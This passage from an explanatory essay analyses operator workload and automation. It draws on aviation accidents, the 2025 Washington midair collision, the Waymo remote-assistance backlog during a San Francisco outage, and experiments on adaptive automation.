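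Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on the night of 1 June 2009. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in charge. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected because it no longer had reliable readings.

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | A co-pilot takes manual control and soon pulls the nose up |
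| About 45 seconds | A stall warning begins to sound continuously |
| About 1 minute | The probes are working again, but the aircraft has climbed to nearly 38,000 feet and is stalling |
| About 1 minute 40 seconds | The captain returns to the cockpit |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board |

The crew had little to do physically. They had to keep the nose angle and engine power at sensible settings, recognise that the airspeed readings were wrong, and follow the procedure for that fault. Once the aircraft had stalled, they had to lower the nose so the wings could produce enough lift again.

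In its final report (2012), the French investigation agency, the BEA, concluded that the crew probably never understood that they had simply lost their airspeed readings, and never recognised the stall. It also concluded that surprise at the autopilot disconnection played a major role. The messages on the cockpit display listed functions that had stopped working without identifying the blocked probes as the cause. The stall warning was also confusing, because it stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers rejected the data, and could start again when a pilot correctly lowered the nose.

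Most of the extra work was therefore mental. The pilots had to work out what was happening and what the automation had stopped doing, while flying by hand at an altitude where they had hardly ever done so. The case is good evidence that a crew can fail to cope with a return to manual control even when the fault is small and lasts about a minute. However, we can't tell from the report how busy the pilots felt, or separate the effects of lack of capacity from those of surprise and lack of practice.

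### A long list of messages

Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380 with 469 people on board, left Singapore for Sydney on 4 November 2010. About four minutes after take-off, one of its four engines burst. Fragments cut through wiring and damaged the fuel and hydraulic systems. The cockpit display began to list faults, many with a procedure for the crew to follow.

The crew received dozens of messages and took about 50 minutes to work through the first set of procedures. Then they calculated whether they could stop on the runway, checked how the aircraft handled, and landed about an hour and three-quarters after the engine burst. The aircraft stopped with roughly 150 metres of runway left, and nobody on board was hurt.

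This crew had far more tasks to do than the crew of flight 447. But the aircraft was still controllable, and the autopilot flew it most of the time. Five pilots were also in the cockpit, because two senior captains were on board to carry out checks. The captain could fly and make decisions while the others read procedures, did calculations or looked at the wing from the cabin.

The display gave detailed information about each system separately, but it could not show that a single burst had caused all the faults, or whether every recommended action was safe with a damaged wing. The pilots had to judge that themselves, and they chose not to transfer fuel through a system they no longer trusted. The same display would have been dangerous if they had needed to work through all the messages before they could keep the aircraft in the air.

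The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report (2013) traced the burst to a badly made oil pipe. It concentrated on the engine and did not measure the crew's workload. The flight shows that a crew can cope with a very large number of demands, but not how much the extra pilots, the time available or the crew's skill helped.

### Two control positions, one controller

The collision near Washington in January 2025 is a better test of whether workload damages awareness, though it offers little evidence about automation. An Army helicopter and American Airlines flight 5342, a regional airliner, collided at night as the airliner was about to land at Reagan National Airport. All 67 people aboard both aircraft died.

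*Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the NTSB's final report on the accident, gives the number of aircraft that one controller in the airport tower was responsible for. He was working both helicopter control and local control, which handles aeroplanes landing and taking off.

| Time before the collision | Aircraft | Helicopters among them |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 8 | 3 |
| 13 minutes | 10 | 5 |
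| 7 minutes | 8 | 4 |
| 3½ minutes | 10 | 4 |
| 90 seconds | 12 | 5 |

About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the airliner. The instructor pilot replied that they had it in sight and asked to keep clear of it visually, and the controller agreed. The investigators think the instructor was probably looking at a different aircraft. The controller meant to tell the airliner's crew about the helicopter too, but went on to other aircraft. An automatic conflict alert came on 26 seconds before the collision. About six seconds later, the controller asked whether the helicopter crew still had the airliner in sight, then told them to pass behind it. They did not hear the instruction to pass behind because one of them had briefly pressed the transmit button.

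The controller's radio traffic rose from about 4.5 transmissions a minute to 7.7 in the last three minutes. He spent 72 of the last 120 seconds speaking or listening. That left 48 seconds, or four seconds for each aircraft, though he had somewhat more time than this because he could look at one aircraft while listening to another.

In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB attributes the tower team's loss of situation awareness and poorer performance to "the high workload of the combined helicopter and local control positions". It lists this after other causes, including a helicopter route too close to a runway approach, heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other, and the helicopter crew's failure to do so. With separate positions, one controller would have handled seven aeroplanes and another the five helicopters. The NTSB concluded only that the helicopter crew "might" then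 have received a better warning.

The tower had combined the two positions even though people were available to staff both, according to the board's findings, which NTSB chair Homendy (2026) presented to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. The controller had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision and had considered asking for the positions to be split, but then a helicopter left his airspace. Some colleagues thought that combining the positions reduced workload and improved awareness, because one person heard everything and didn't have to coordinate with anyone. They may well be right when traffic is light.

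The controller still had both aircraft in sight, but he wrongly judged from their speeds that the airliner would land before the helicopter reached its path. This was an error in projection, the third level of situation awareness in Endsley's model. Similarly, controllers in the Atlanta experiment rarely identified a conflict two minutes ahead. High workload could explain why he did not check his prediction again. The helicopter crew's assurance could also explain it, because controllers at this airport constantly relied on such assurances and had seen them work.

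His own account only partly fits the workload explanation. He rated the traffic volume at four out of five, but thought his workload was decreasing around the time of the accident. The investigators inferred that he probably felt overwhelmed again because there were now twelve aircraft, two more than when he had felt overwhelmed earlier. They also cited in support the same human factors research, including work by Endsley, that one might use the accident to test, so their conclusion is not fully independent evidence for the theory.

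The supervisor's mistake is easier to establish. He said the positions had not needed to be split because there was only one helicopter at a time, but the records show three to five at each of the times in the table. He had spent more than two hours in the supervisor's position without a break, and the investigators attributed his poor awareness to reduced alertness and complacency. Two people on the same team may therefore have had poor awareness for opposite reasons, one from doing too much and the other from watching for too long.

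The conflict alert did not help the controller judge how urgent the problem was. According to *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wilson, 2026), the NTSB's presentation on the controllers, such alerts were common at the airport and looked and sounded the same however serious the conflict was. Controllers may have become used to them. The investigators also suggest that the controller asked a question because it took less thought than issuing a full safety alert, which would have needed the other aircraft's position and an instruction to turn, climb or descend.

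### One power cut, many requests

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. When a car's software is uncertain, it can send a request for a remote staff member to confirm that the car may proceed.

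According to testimony reported by The Voice of San Francisco, the cars coped in the early stages, but requests for checks built up as the outage continued into the evening. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The company acknowledges that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog, and that delayed answers added to the congestion. It eventually suspended the service, directed the cars to park and brought them back to its depots in waves.

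*SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. The county transport authority, SFCTA, said the surge also delayed answers on a separate hotline for the emergency services. The city's dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency staff were on hold for 53 minutes in at least one case.

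Waymo (2026) says that in February 2026 it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. That can be enough for most of the year and still be far too few on one evening.

Suppose a company has 1,200 cars. Each asks for help once every five hours on average, and each request takes an assistant one minute. The cars then make four requests a minute, which keeps four assistants busy on average. If the cars ask independently of one another, ten assistants are enough about 99.7% of the time.

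Then a power cut affects 300 of the cars, and each of them starts sending a request every 20 minutes. Those cars send 15 requests a minute and the other 900 send 3, for a total of 18. Ten assistants can answer only 10 a minute, so the backlog initially grows by 8 a minute. It stops growing only because a waiting car does not send another request. If the assistants answer requests in order, the wait settles at about 22 minutes, and about half of the 300 cars are stopped at any moment.

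Average demand would not have warned the company. One such outage a year, lasting six hours, raises the average number of assistants needed from 4 to about 4.01. The company needs to know how likely the cars are to ask at the same time. For *n* cars, each with a probability *p* of needing an assistant at any moment, the variance in the number of assistants needed is

*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*],

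where *r* is the correlation between any two cars. With 1,200 cars and a *p* of 1 in 300, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 2 if the cars are independent. A correlation of only 0.01 raises it to about 7. In a large fleet, independent requests even out and shared causes do not, so a company that has never had a large outage may believe it has plenty of staff.

Because the checks shared a cause, one answer may also serve many cars. Waymo says it is giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was new, and is adapting them to the fleet's present size. Fewer checks will reduce the backlog but also remove a safeguard in unusual conditions, so the company has to show that the cars' decisions were usually right without confirmation.

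Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of driverless cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's account broadly fits that description, but it omits how many requests came in, how long each took and how well the assistants understood what they saw. Such figures are hard to obtain for any company. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies answered a senator's questions and none disclosed how often remote staff step in. The incident is therefore good evidence of overload in the service as a whole, but not of any individual assistant's workload or awareness.

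### Time, explanation and help

| Case | Time available | What the automation made clear | People sharing the load |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Airlines 006 | Some time while the autopilot compensated, then almost none | Very little about how hard it was working | The cockpit crew, most of them occupied with the engine |
| Air France 447 | About four minutes | That it had disconnected, but not clearly why | Two pilots, then three |
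| Qantas 32 | Nearly two hours | Many separate faults, but not the overall damage | Five pilots |
| Washington collision | Two minutes from the first warning to the helicopter, 26 seconds from the alert | That there was a conflict, but not how serious it was | One controller for both jobs, with an assistant and a supervisor |
| San Francisco power cut | Hours for the company, but much less for an ambulance behind a stopped car | Each car could ask for a check, but did not take account of the wider outage | Remote assistants shared by a whole fleet |

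The number of demands on a crew is a poor predictor of how these cases ended. The Qantas crew had the longest list of demands and landed safely, while the Air France crew had a short list and crashed. Time seems to matter more. The Qantas crew spent 50 minutes on procedures, and the Air France crew had about four minutes. But extra time only helps if the crew knows it is needed. The China Airlines crew had time while the autopilot was still holding the aircraft, but they spent it on the engine.

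Extra people helped the Qantas crew because they were already in the cockpit and the captain could give them separate tasks. The Washington tower had qualified controllers on a break in the same building, but someone had to notice that the controller needed them, and the person responsible for noticing believed there was only one helicopter. In the San Francisco case, sharing staff across the fleet saved labour on ordinary days, but a problem in one neighbourhood could delay answers elsewhere.

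None of the automated systems in the table explained the whole situation, even on the flight that ended safely. An early indication of which problem needs immediate attention may therefore matter more than a full explanation. This is tentative, because the five cases differ in almost every respect, so we cannot separate the effects of time, explanation and help.

### Why accidents are weak evidence about causes

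Investigators know which detail mattered, but the Washington controller had to choose where to look without knowing the outcome. He had twelve aircraft, which make 66 possible pairs, and only one pair collided. The NTSB concluded that his assistant should have been watching the aircraft in the last two minutes before the collision instead of writing down what the helicopters were doing. But it also describes note-taking as a routine part of her job, and nobody would have questioned her notes if the aircraft hadn't collided.

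Accident reports are also written only after something has gone wrong. If controllers had combined the two positions on hundreds of busy evenings without a collision, we could not work out from the accident report alone how much the arrangement raised the risk. As with errors in light traffic, we would need to know how many hours controllers worked with the positions combined and how many with them separate.

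Some studies count events that people handled well. Homendy cites observations at two US control centres, where on average 15% of threats, such as a garbled or mistaken reply from a pilot, led to an error, and 13% of errors led to a reduced margin of safety. At those rates, 1,000 threats would lead to about 150 errors, and about 20 of those would reduce the margin of safety. An investigator who studied only those 20 would not see how controllers handled the other 980.

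The Air France investigators also compared the accident with about a dozen earlier flights in which crews of similar aircraft lost airspeed readings at cruising altitude but kept control. These flights suggest that a sudden return to manual control does not inevitably overwhelm people. A better question for researchers is what differed between the crews that coped and the one that did not.

A China Airlines pilot flying by hand would have felt the aircraft pulling to the right, but would also have had less attention for restarting the engine. The accident report is not enough to establish how that flight would have gone, but investigators can partly answer such questions by recreating events in a simulator. After the Washington accident, an Army pilot retraced the helicopter's route in similar conditions and said he had too little spare capacity to attend easily to anything else. This is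 only one pilot's account, and it may have been influenced by his presumably knowing why the investigators were asking.

Norman took part in an informal re-creation of the fuel leak in a Boeing 727 simulator. The second officer had read the original report, so he had reason to watch the control wheel. He still did not notice that it had turned, because normal cockpit work drew his attention elsewhere. One informal trial proves little, but this result makes it harder to blame the original crew for missing a cue that looks obvious in the report.

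## Which parts of workload operators can still control

Even in a crisis, operators usually control some of their workload, and they control more of it beforehand. The crew of Qantas flight 32 could choose which fault messages to deal with first and share the work among five pilots, though they could not stop the messages. The Washington controller could not reduce the traffic, but he could have asked for someone to take over one of his two positions.

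### Who sets the load

| Source of load | Examples | Who mostly sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Events | Traffic, weather, faults | Nobody in the control room or cockpit |
| Equipment | Alarms, displays, how much work the automation hands back | Designers |
| Organisation | Staffing, procedures, training, length of shifts | Employers and regulators |
| Way of working | Order, timing and thoroughness of tasks, delegation, requests for help | The operator |

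A single demand often has several of these sources. Bad weather may force a late change of runway, but the design of the flight computer determines how much typing the change requires. The airline decides whether the crew may type at low altitude, and the crew decide whether to accept the change or ask for more time.

The same division applies to the invented example in which a fault raised the demand on an operator to 125% of capacity. The fault itself accounted for 30 points, which the operator could do little about. Another 60 came from running the process, because the designers had made the automation hand everything back at once. The last 35 came from rebuilding a picture of the process and finding out what the automation had been doing. That load depended partly on the displays and partly on how closely the operator had been watching before the fault.

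### Cheaper ways of doing the same job

The classic evidence that operators regulate their own load comes from Sperandio's research on air traffic controllers. In his 1971 study, controllers switched to more economical methods as their workload rose. He argued that an operator's choice of method depends on the person's training, age and health, the demands of the task, and the current workload. The method in turn affects the workload, which creates a feedback loop. He thought ergonomists spent a lot of effort measuring workload and too little studying this loop. *Regulation of Working Methods as a Function of Work-Load* (Sperandio, 1978) discusses what the idea means for system design.

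A hypothetical example shows how much work a controller can save by changing method. A controller gives six aircraft bound for one airport their own direct routes. Any two of them might come too close, so there are 15 pairs to check. With twelve aircraft, direct routes would make 66 pairs. If the controller instead puts all twelve on one standard route at the same speed, one behind another, each needs checking only against the one in front. That makes 11 pairs, fewer than for six aircraft on direct routes. However, the aircraft fly further and burn more fuel, which the airlines pay for.

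A controller might give the same workload rating in both cases but would have less spare capacity with twelve aircraft, having already switched to the less demanding method. If the load rose further, the controller would have to work harder or leave something out. A supervisor could perhaps learn more from noticing which method a controller is using than from asking how busy they feel.

Loft, Sanderson and colleagues (2007), in *Modeling and Predicting Mental Workload in En Route Air Traffic Control*, reviewed research on controllers who handle aircraft between airports and proposed a model that predicts workload from how operators manage it. Such a model has to predict both the amount of traffic and what the controller will do about it. That makes forecasting harder, but a forecast based only on the number of aircraft would miss the reduction in workload in the example above.

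Pilots regulate their workload too. According to *Crew workload strategies in advanced cockpits*, people manage their time, resources and effort to get acceptable performance at a comfortable workload. Operators partly decide what performance is acceptable, and they can make a job comfortable by doing it less thoroughly.

Arnegard (1991), in *Operator Strategies Under Varying Conditions of Workload*, found that people doing a resource management task developed a strategy over time that helped them handle high workload more efficiently but was also associated with errors of complacency. An efficient strategy often saves work by leaving out checks that rarely find anything. This may cause no problems for months, until a fault occurs that one of those checks would have found.

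An employer could forbid such shortcuts by prescribing one method for all conditions, but a controller with twelve aircraft could then not switch to a method that takes less effort. Dekker, the critic of folk models, has argued more generally that variation in how people work is an asset as well as a source of error.

### What pilots put off

Pilots learn to set priorities with the rule "aviate, navigate, communicate," which means flying the aircraft first, then attending to where it is going, and only then talking to anyone. The rule is easy to remember under pressure but too general for some situations. A crew running low on fuel may need to tell a controller early, while a shorter route is still available.

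In 1994, Raby and Wickens studied what pilots do when they have more tasks than they have time for. The pilots set priorities under high workload, but they clearly differed in how they scheduled the work. Other studies suggest that people rarely try to calculate the best order, and that they plan ahead when workload is low but mostly react to events when it is high. This is understandable, because five tasks can be done in 120 different orders, and comparing even a few of them takes time away from the tasks.

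*Strategic Task Management* treats this scheduling as separate from staying aware and making decisions, although teams need all three when workload is high. For example, a crew could fully understand a fault and still deal with the wrong part of it first.

Chou, Madhavan and Funk found errors in managing cockpit tasks in 23% of 324 accident reports and 49% of 470 incident reports. This suggests that such errors matter, but accident and incident reports don't measure how often pilots make them in ordinary flying.

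Pilots sometimes drop a task without deciding to, because they become so absorbed in one problem that they stop switching to the others. A pilot who deliberately postpones a check can leave a reminder, such as a checklist open at the unfinished line, but one who is absorbed leaves no reminder and may later remember the check as done. The crew at Detroit, whose checklist was interrupted before they had verified the flaps, would have needed such a reminder to return to it.

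### Working harder

Operators can also maintain their performance under high demands by making more effort, which the psychologist Robert Hockey described in his model of compensatory control. 1Cademy's *Compensatory Control Model*, a short teaching summary, describes two levels of control. People do well-practised work automatically when conditions are easy. When demands exceed what automatic control can handle, they take deliberate control and put in extra effort. This works for a while, but effort is limited, and long periods of strain may exhaust it, causing performance to fall.

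Kahneman doubted that people could increase their effort much just by deciding to. In Hockey's model, people have more control over their effort, but neither he nor Kahneman thought that effort could replace missing capacity for long.

If Hockey is right, performance on the main task will often decline last. Before that, an operator may neglect less important jobs, take shortcuts or finish the shift exhausted. Suppose two controllers each get through a busy hour without a mistake, one with effort to spare and the other at the limit. The second would be much less able to handle a fault in the next five minutes. A supervisor who waits for mistakes before sending help will probably send it too late.

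### Bringing 125% down to 90%

The operator in the invented example can get below full capacity by combining two of these methods.

| What the operator does | Demand |
|---|---|
| Tries to do everything at once | 125% |
| Puts off finding out what the automation has been doing (15 points) | 110% |
| Also hands a colleague a third of the work of running the process (20 points) | 90% |

Both steps have drawbacks. Suppose the operator needs 45 seconds to explain the situation to the colleague. Removing 20 points of load saves 12 seconds a minute, so the operator recovers those 45 seconds only after 3¾ minutes. In a ten-minute fault, the explanation adds an average of 7.5 points, bringing the load to 97.5%, which the operator can just manage. In a three-minute fault, asking for help would take more of the operator's time than it saved. If the two agree beforehand who will take over what, they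 can skip most of the explanation.

The postponed work still has to be done. Over ten minutes it adds up to 1.5 minutes of full attention, and an operator who is still 90% busy would need another 15 minutes to catch up.

The greater harm may be to the operator's awareness. Suppose the fault is Bainbridge's leaking tank, where automatic control hides the leak and the position of the inlet valve is the best clue to what is wrong. The operator has put off checking what the automation has been doing because keeping the process running seemed more urgent. For a third of the process, the operator also now relies entirely on reports from the colleague, who may not realise which readings bear on the fault.

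Controllers in the Atlanta experiment similarly lost track of aircraft they had already dealt with. Operators can't avoid this problem entirely, because they must choose what to ignore before they know what they would have learned from it. They could reduce it by quickly checking the largest automatic corrections and leaving the rest until later.

### Moving work to quieter times

Operators and their employers can also move tasks out of busy periods. US regulations forbid airline crews from doing anything not required for safe operation during taxi, take-off and landing, and during all other flight below 10,000 feet except cruise. Some airlines have also banned reprogramming the flight computer at low altitude. Anaesthetists can do the same without a rule, by taking a measurement before the operation gets busy.

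Preparing early can increase total work. Suppose one arrival in four involves a late runway change, and setting up the computer for the second runway takes two minutes. Over four flights, a crew that waits for the change does two minutes of this work, all of it near the airport. A crew that prepares for the second runway on every flight does eight minutes, all of it in the cruise. This is four times as much work, but none of it falls in the phase when time is shortest. This is the reverse of clumsy automation, but it depends on the crew guessing the right runway.

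A crew can agree in advance who will fly and who will deal with a problem. This division of work is useful whatever the problem is, including a fault they have not foreseen and so cannot prepare for in detail.

Once a fault has begun, the next best option is often to gain time. A crew can ask for a holding pattern, or decline a late runway change that they can't carry out safely. In the invented example, an operator with 10% of capacity to spare needed 35 minutes to regain an understanding of the situation and question the automation. If a colleague takes over other work that uses 20 points of capacity, the operator has 30% to spare and can finish in under 12 minutes. An operator with both help and extra time may therefore not have to leave any task undone for long.

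Operators have to split a control position between two people early, because the handover adds work. If the Washington controller had needed ten seconds to describe each of his five helicopters to a colleague, the handover would have taken 50 seconds. In the last two minutes before the collision, he had 48 seconds when he was neither speaking nor listening on the radio. Asking for help 15 minutes earlier, when he first felt overwhelmed, would have been much easier.

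### Deciding when to use the automation

Operators who can switch on automation can also use it to shed load. Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, distinguish three kinds of automation. Static automation does a fixed share of the work while it is on. The operator can change that share to suit the situation if the automation is adaptable, while adaptive automation changes it based on signs such as the operator's heart rate, eye movements or performance. They point out that adaptable automation gives pilots an extra task when they may already have too many.

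In the NASA-funded study *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues tried to measure the burden of that extra task. Undergraduates used a joystick to keep a moving circle on a target while keeping two fuel tanks at a set level and watching four gauges for faults that an automatic system had failed to correct. To test awareness, the researchers also had them try to remember the readings on other displays.

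In one experiment, half the participants could press a key to automate the joystick task for ten seconds, as often as they liked. Each of the other participants was paired with someone from this group and received the automation at the same moments, but could not control it. Those who controlled the automation rated their workload at 73.5 out of 100 on the NASA-TLX, compared with 60.5 for their partners, and managed the fuel less well. Situation awareness did not differ significantly between the groups.

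Bailey and colleagues conclude that choosing when to use automation had become an extra task. People had to watch their own performance and decide whether they needed help, which took attention from everything else.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment gave adaptable automation little chance to reduce workload. Each key press automated the joystick task for only ten seconds, and most people used the automation only about 7% of the time. Even if the joystick task had been their entire job, that would have saved only about 7% of the work. A pilot who switches on an autopilot once and leaves it on for an hour makes far fewer decisions about when to use it.

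People who pressed the key more often reported more workload and did worse on the joystick task. The researchers suggest that using the automation distracted them, but people who were struggling would also have asked for help more often. The researchers appear to have counted three trials by each of 18 people as 54 separate results, which makes the link look more certain than it is.

### Leaving the decision to the system

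In the other experiment by Bailey and colleagues, the system controlled when the joystick task switched between manual and automatic. It recorded participants' brain activity and timed the switches to keep a measure of their engagement steady. These participants rated their workload at 58.6. Their partners, who received the same switches regardless of their own brain activity, rated theirs at 63.3, which was not significantly different.

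Workload was about 15 points higher for people who switched on the automation themselves in one experiment than for those whose brain signals controlled it in the other. The researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two experiments, so differences between the groups could explain some of this gap. However, the partners in the two experiments gave fairly similar ratings (63.3 and 60.5), which makes that less likely. The comparison is reasonable evidence that deciding when to switch on the automation added to these students' workload. It is not evidence that reading brain signals helped them much, because the system did not significantly reduce workload compared with an unrelated schedule.

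The awareness results give slightly more support to the brain-based system. People prone to complacency about automation were less aware than others when they received someone else's schedule, but not when the system followed their own brain signals.

A system like this could be slow to respond to a sudden fault. It calculated engagement over the previous 20 seconds, so ten seconds after the fault, half the data would still come from before it. A shorter period would make the system faster but also more likely to react to random variation.

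A system can also assess operators by their performance. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, had 16 young adults supervise an uncrewed aircraft and an uncrewed ground vehicle in simulated five-minute reconnaissance missions. The participants identified targets seen from the aircraft, dealt with obstacles in front of the ground vehicle, answered radio calls and watched for icons that moved on a map.

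Everyone worked under three conditions. The first had no automation. In the second, software took over target identification halfway through the mission. In the third, it did so at the same point, but only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the changes on the map so far. The first two rows of the table cover the second half of the mission.

| Outcome | No automation | Automation for everyone | Automation only for those below the threshold |
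|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 23% | 43% | 58% |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 30% | 58% | 66% |
| Rated workload, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both kinds of automation helped, which is evidence that relieving people of one demanding task can improve their awareness of the rest, at least while the automation works.

Parasuraman and colleagues also conclude that adaptive automation was better than giving automation to everyone, because people noticed more changes and rated their workload lower. That conclusion is much weaker, because the two conditions were nearly identical. In the missions with higher taskload, every participant fell below the threshold, so everyone received the automation at the same time in both conditions. In the easier missions, the system withheld it only four times, so people got the automation in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions overall.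 Adapting to individual need can hardly explain a large difference between such similar conditions. Chance, or some unreported difference between them, seems more likely.

The experiment also had no condition in which people switched on the automation themselves, so it can't show whether they would have made better or worse decisions than the system.

### When the system suggests and the pilot decides

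A US Army study, *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, tested a compromise. Twenty-four Army aviators, with an average of about 2,600 flying hours, did four tasks at once on a computer: controlling a joystick, managing fuel, answering the radio and responding to warning lights. Software estimated their workload from the tasks in progress, without using any signals from their bodies.

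When the workload estimate rose above an upper limit, the software picked a task to automate. When it fell below a lower limit, the software picked one to give back to the pilot. With voluntary handover, the software only changed the colour of a switch, and the pilot decided what to do. With forced handover, the software automated the task or gave it back itself, and the pilot could not overrule it. Each pilot tried both methods, with and without an extra panel that showed the estimate and the limits.

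These averages combine the sessions with and without the panel.

| Outcome | Voluntary handover | Forced handover |
|---|---|---|
| Rated workload (NASA-TLX, 0 to 100) | 60.8 | 61.6 |
| Perception (0 to 1) | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Radio task (higher is better) | 69 | 44 |

Leaving the handover decision to the pilots did not significantly change their workload. When they made that decision, their comprehension was much better, their perception was somewhat worse, and their projection was about the same. They also did much better on the radio task.

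The suggestions may explain the different result from the NASA-funded comparison. The students had to work out for themselves when they needed help, while the pilots could wait for a switch to change colour and then agree or refuse, which would be an easier decision. But the pilots also had far more experience, and their automation did not switch itself off after ten seconds, so we can't tell from these two studies which difference mattered.

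The gain in comprehension may be smaller than it looks, because one of the questions asked which tasks had been automated during the previous round. Pilots who had operated the switches themselves could answer by remembering what they had done, as the generation effect would predict. This knowledge is useful, but it doesn't show that a pilot understands, for example, why a fuel level is falling.

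Vogl and colleagues also report that pilots trusted the automation more when they controlled the handover. The researchers base this partly on pilots spending less time looking at the fuel task while it was automated, which they treat as a good sign. But the automation was designed to score about 80% on that task, so looking at it less could reflect either justified trust or complacency.

The paper recommends hiding the extra panel during demanding flying because, it argues, the panel raised workload and reduced awareness. Its averages only partly support this. Workload ratings hardly changed with the panel, and although comprehension was lower, projection was considerably higher and pilots combined their tasks more efficiently. The case for hiding the information is therefore weaker than the case for letting pilots decide on the handover.

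Forced handovers may still be necessary when an operator is unconscious or there is no time to ask, but the usual worry is that they surprise people. For example, an adaptive system might take over the radio during a busy period and give it back when the estimated workload drops. The estimate may have dropped because the pilot has stopped other tasks to think about a strange reading, in which case the radio comes back at a bad moment. A system that suggests the change avoids this, provided the pilot notices the suggestion and has time to refuse.

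The adaptive system kept working in all of these experiments, so none of them tested what happens if it fails and hands back several tasks at once. Operators who had been choosing the handovers might cope better because they would at least know which tasks were automated, but none of the studies measured this.

### When operators can no longer manage the load

Managing workload takes attention, so operators get worse at it as they approach overload and may be least able to arrange help when they most need it. This is a good reason for someone else to watch for signs of overload, though the supervisor in Washington shows that this safeguard can fail too. Sending help automatically when traffic reaches a set level would not depend on anyone noticing, but it would sometimes send help to a controller who doesn't need it and miss one struggling with a few difficult aircraft.

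Operators may also avoid asking for help because it looks like admitting they can't cope. Employers influence this by how they respond to requests and by whether they have anyone available to send. Operators who have the right to slow the work down may rarely do so if they expect a reprimand for every delay.

Crew size is almost entirely outside the operator's control. Some in the aviation industry have proposed letting one pilot fly the cruise alone while the other rests. In the invented example, a pilot alone could put off 15 points of work but could not hand 20 points to a colleague, so the load would stay at 110% until the other pilot had woken up, reached the cockpit and heard what was happening. On Air France flight 447, the aircraft was already stalling when the captain returned from his rest, which shows how little a returning colleague may be able to contribute in the time left.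 Two co-pilots were in the cockpit, so the accident does not show what a pilot alone would have done.
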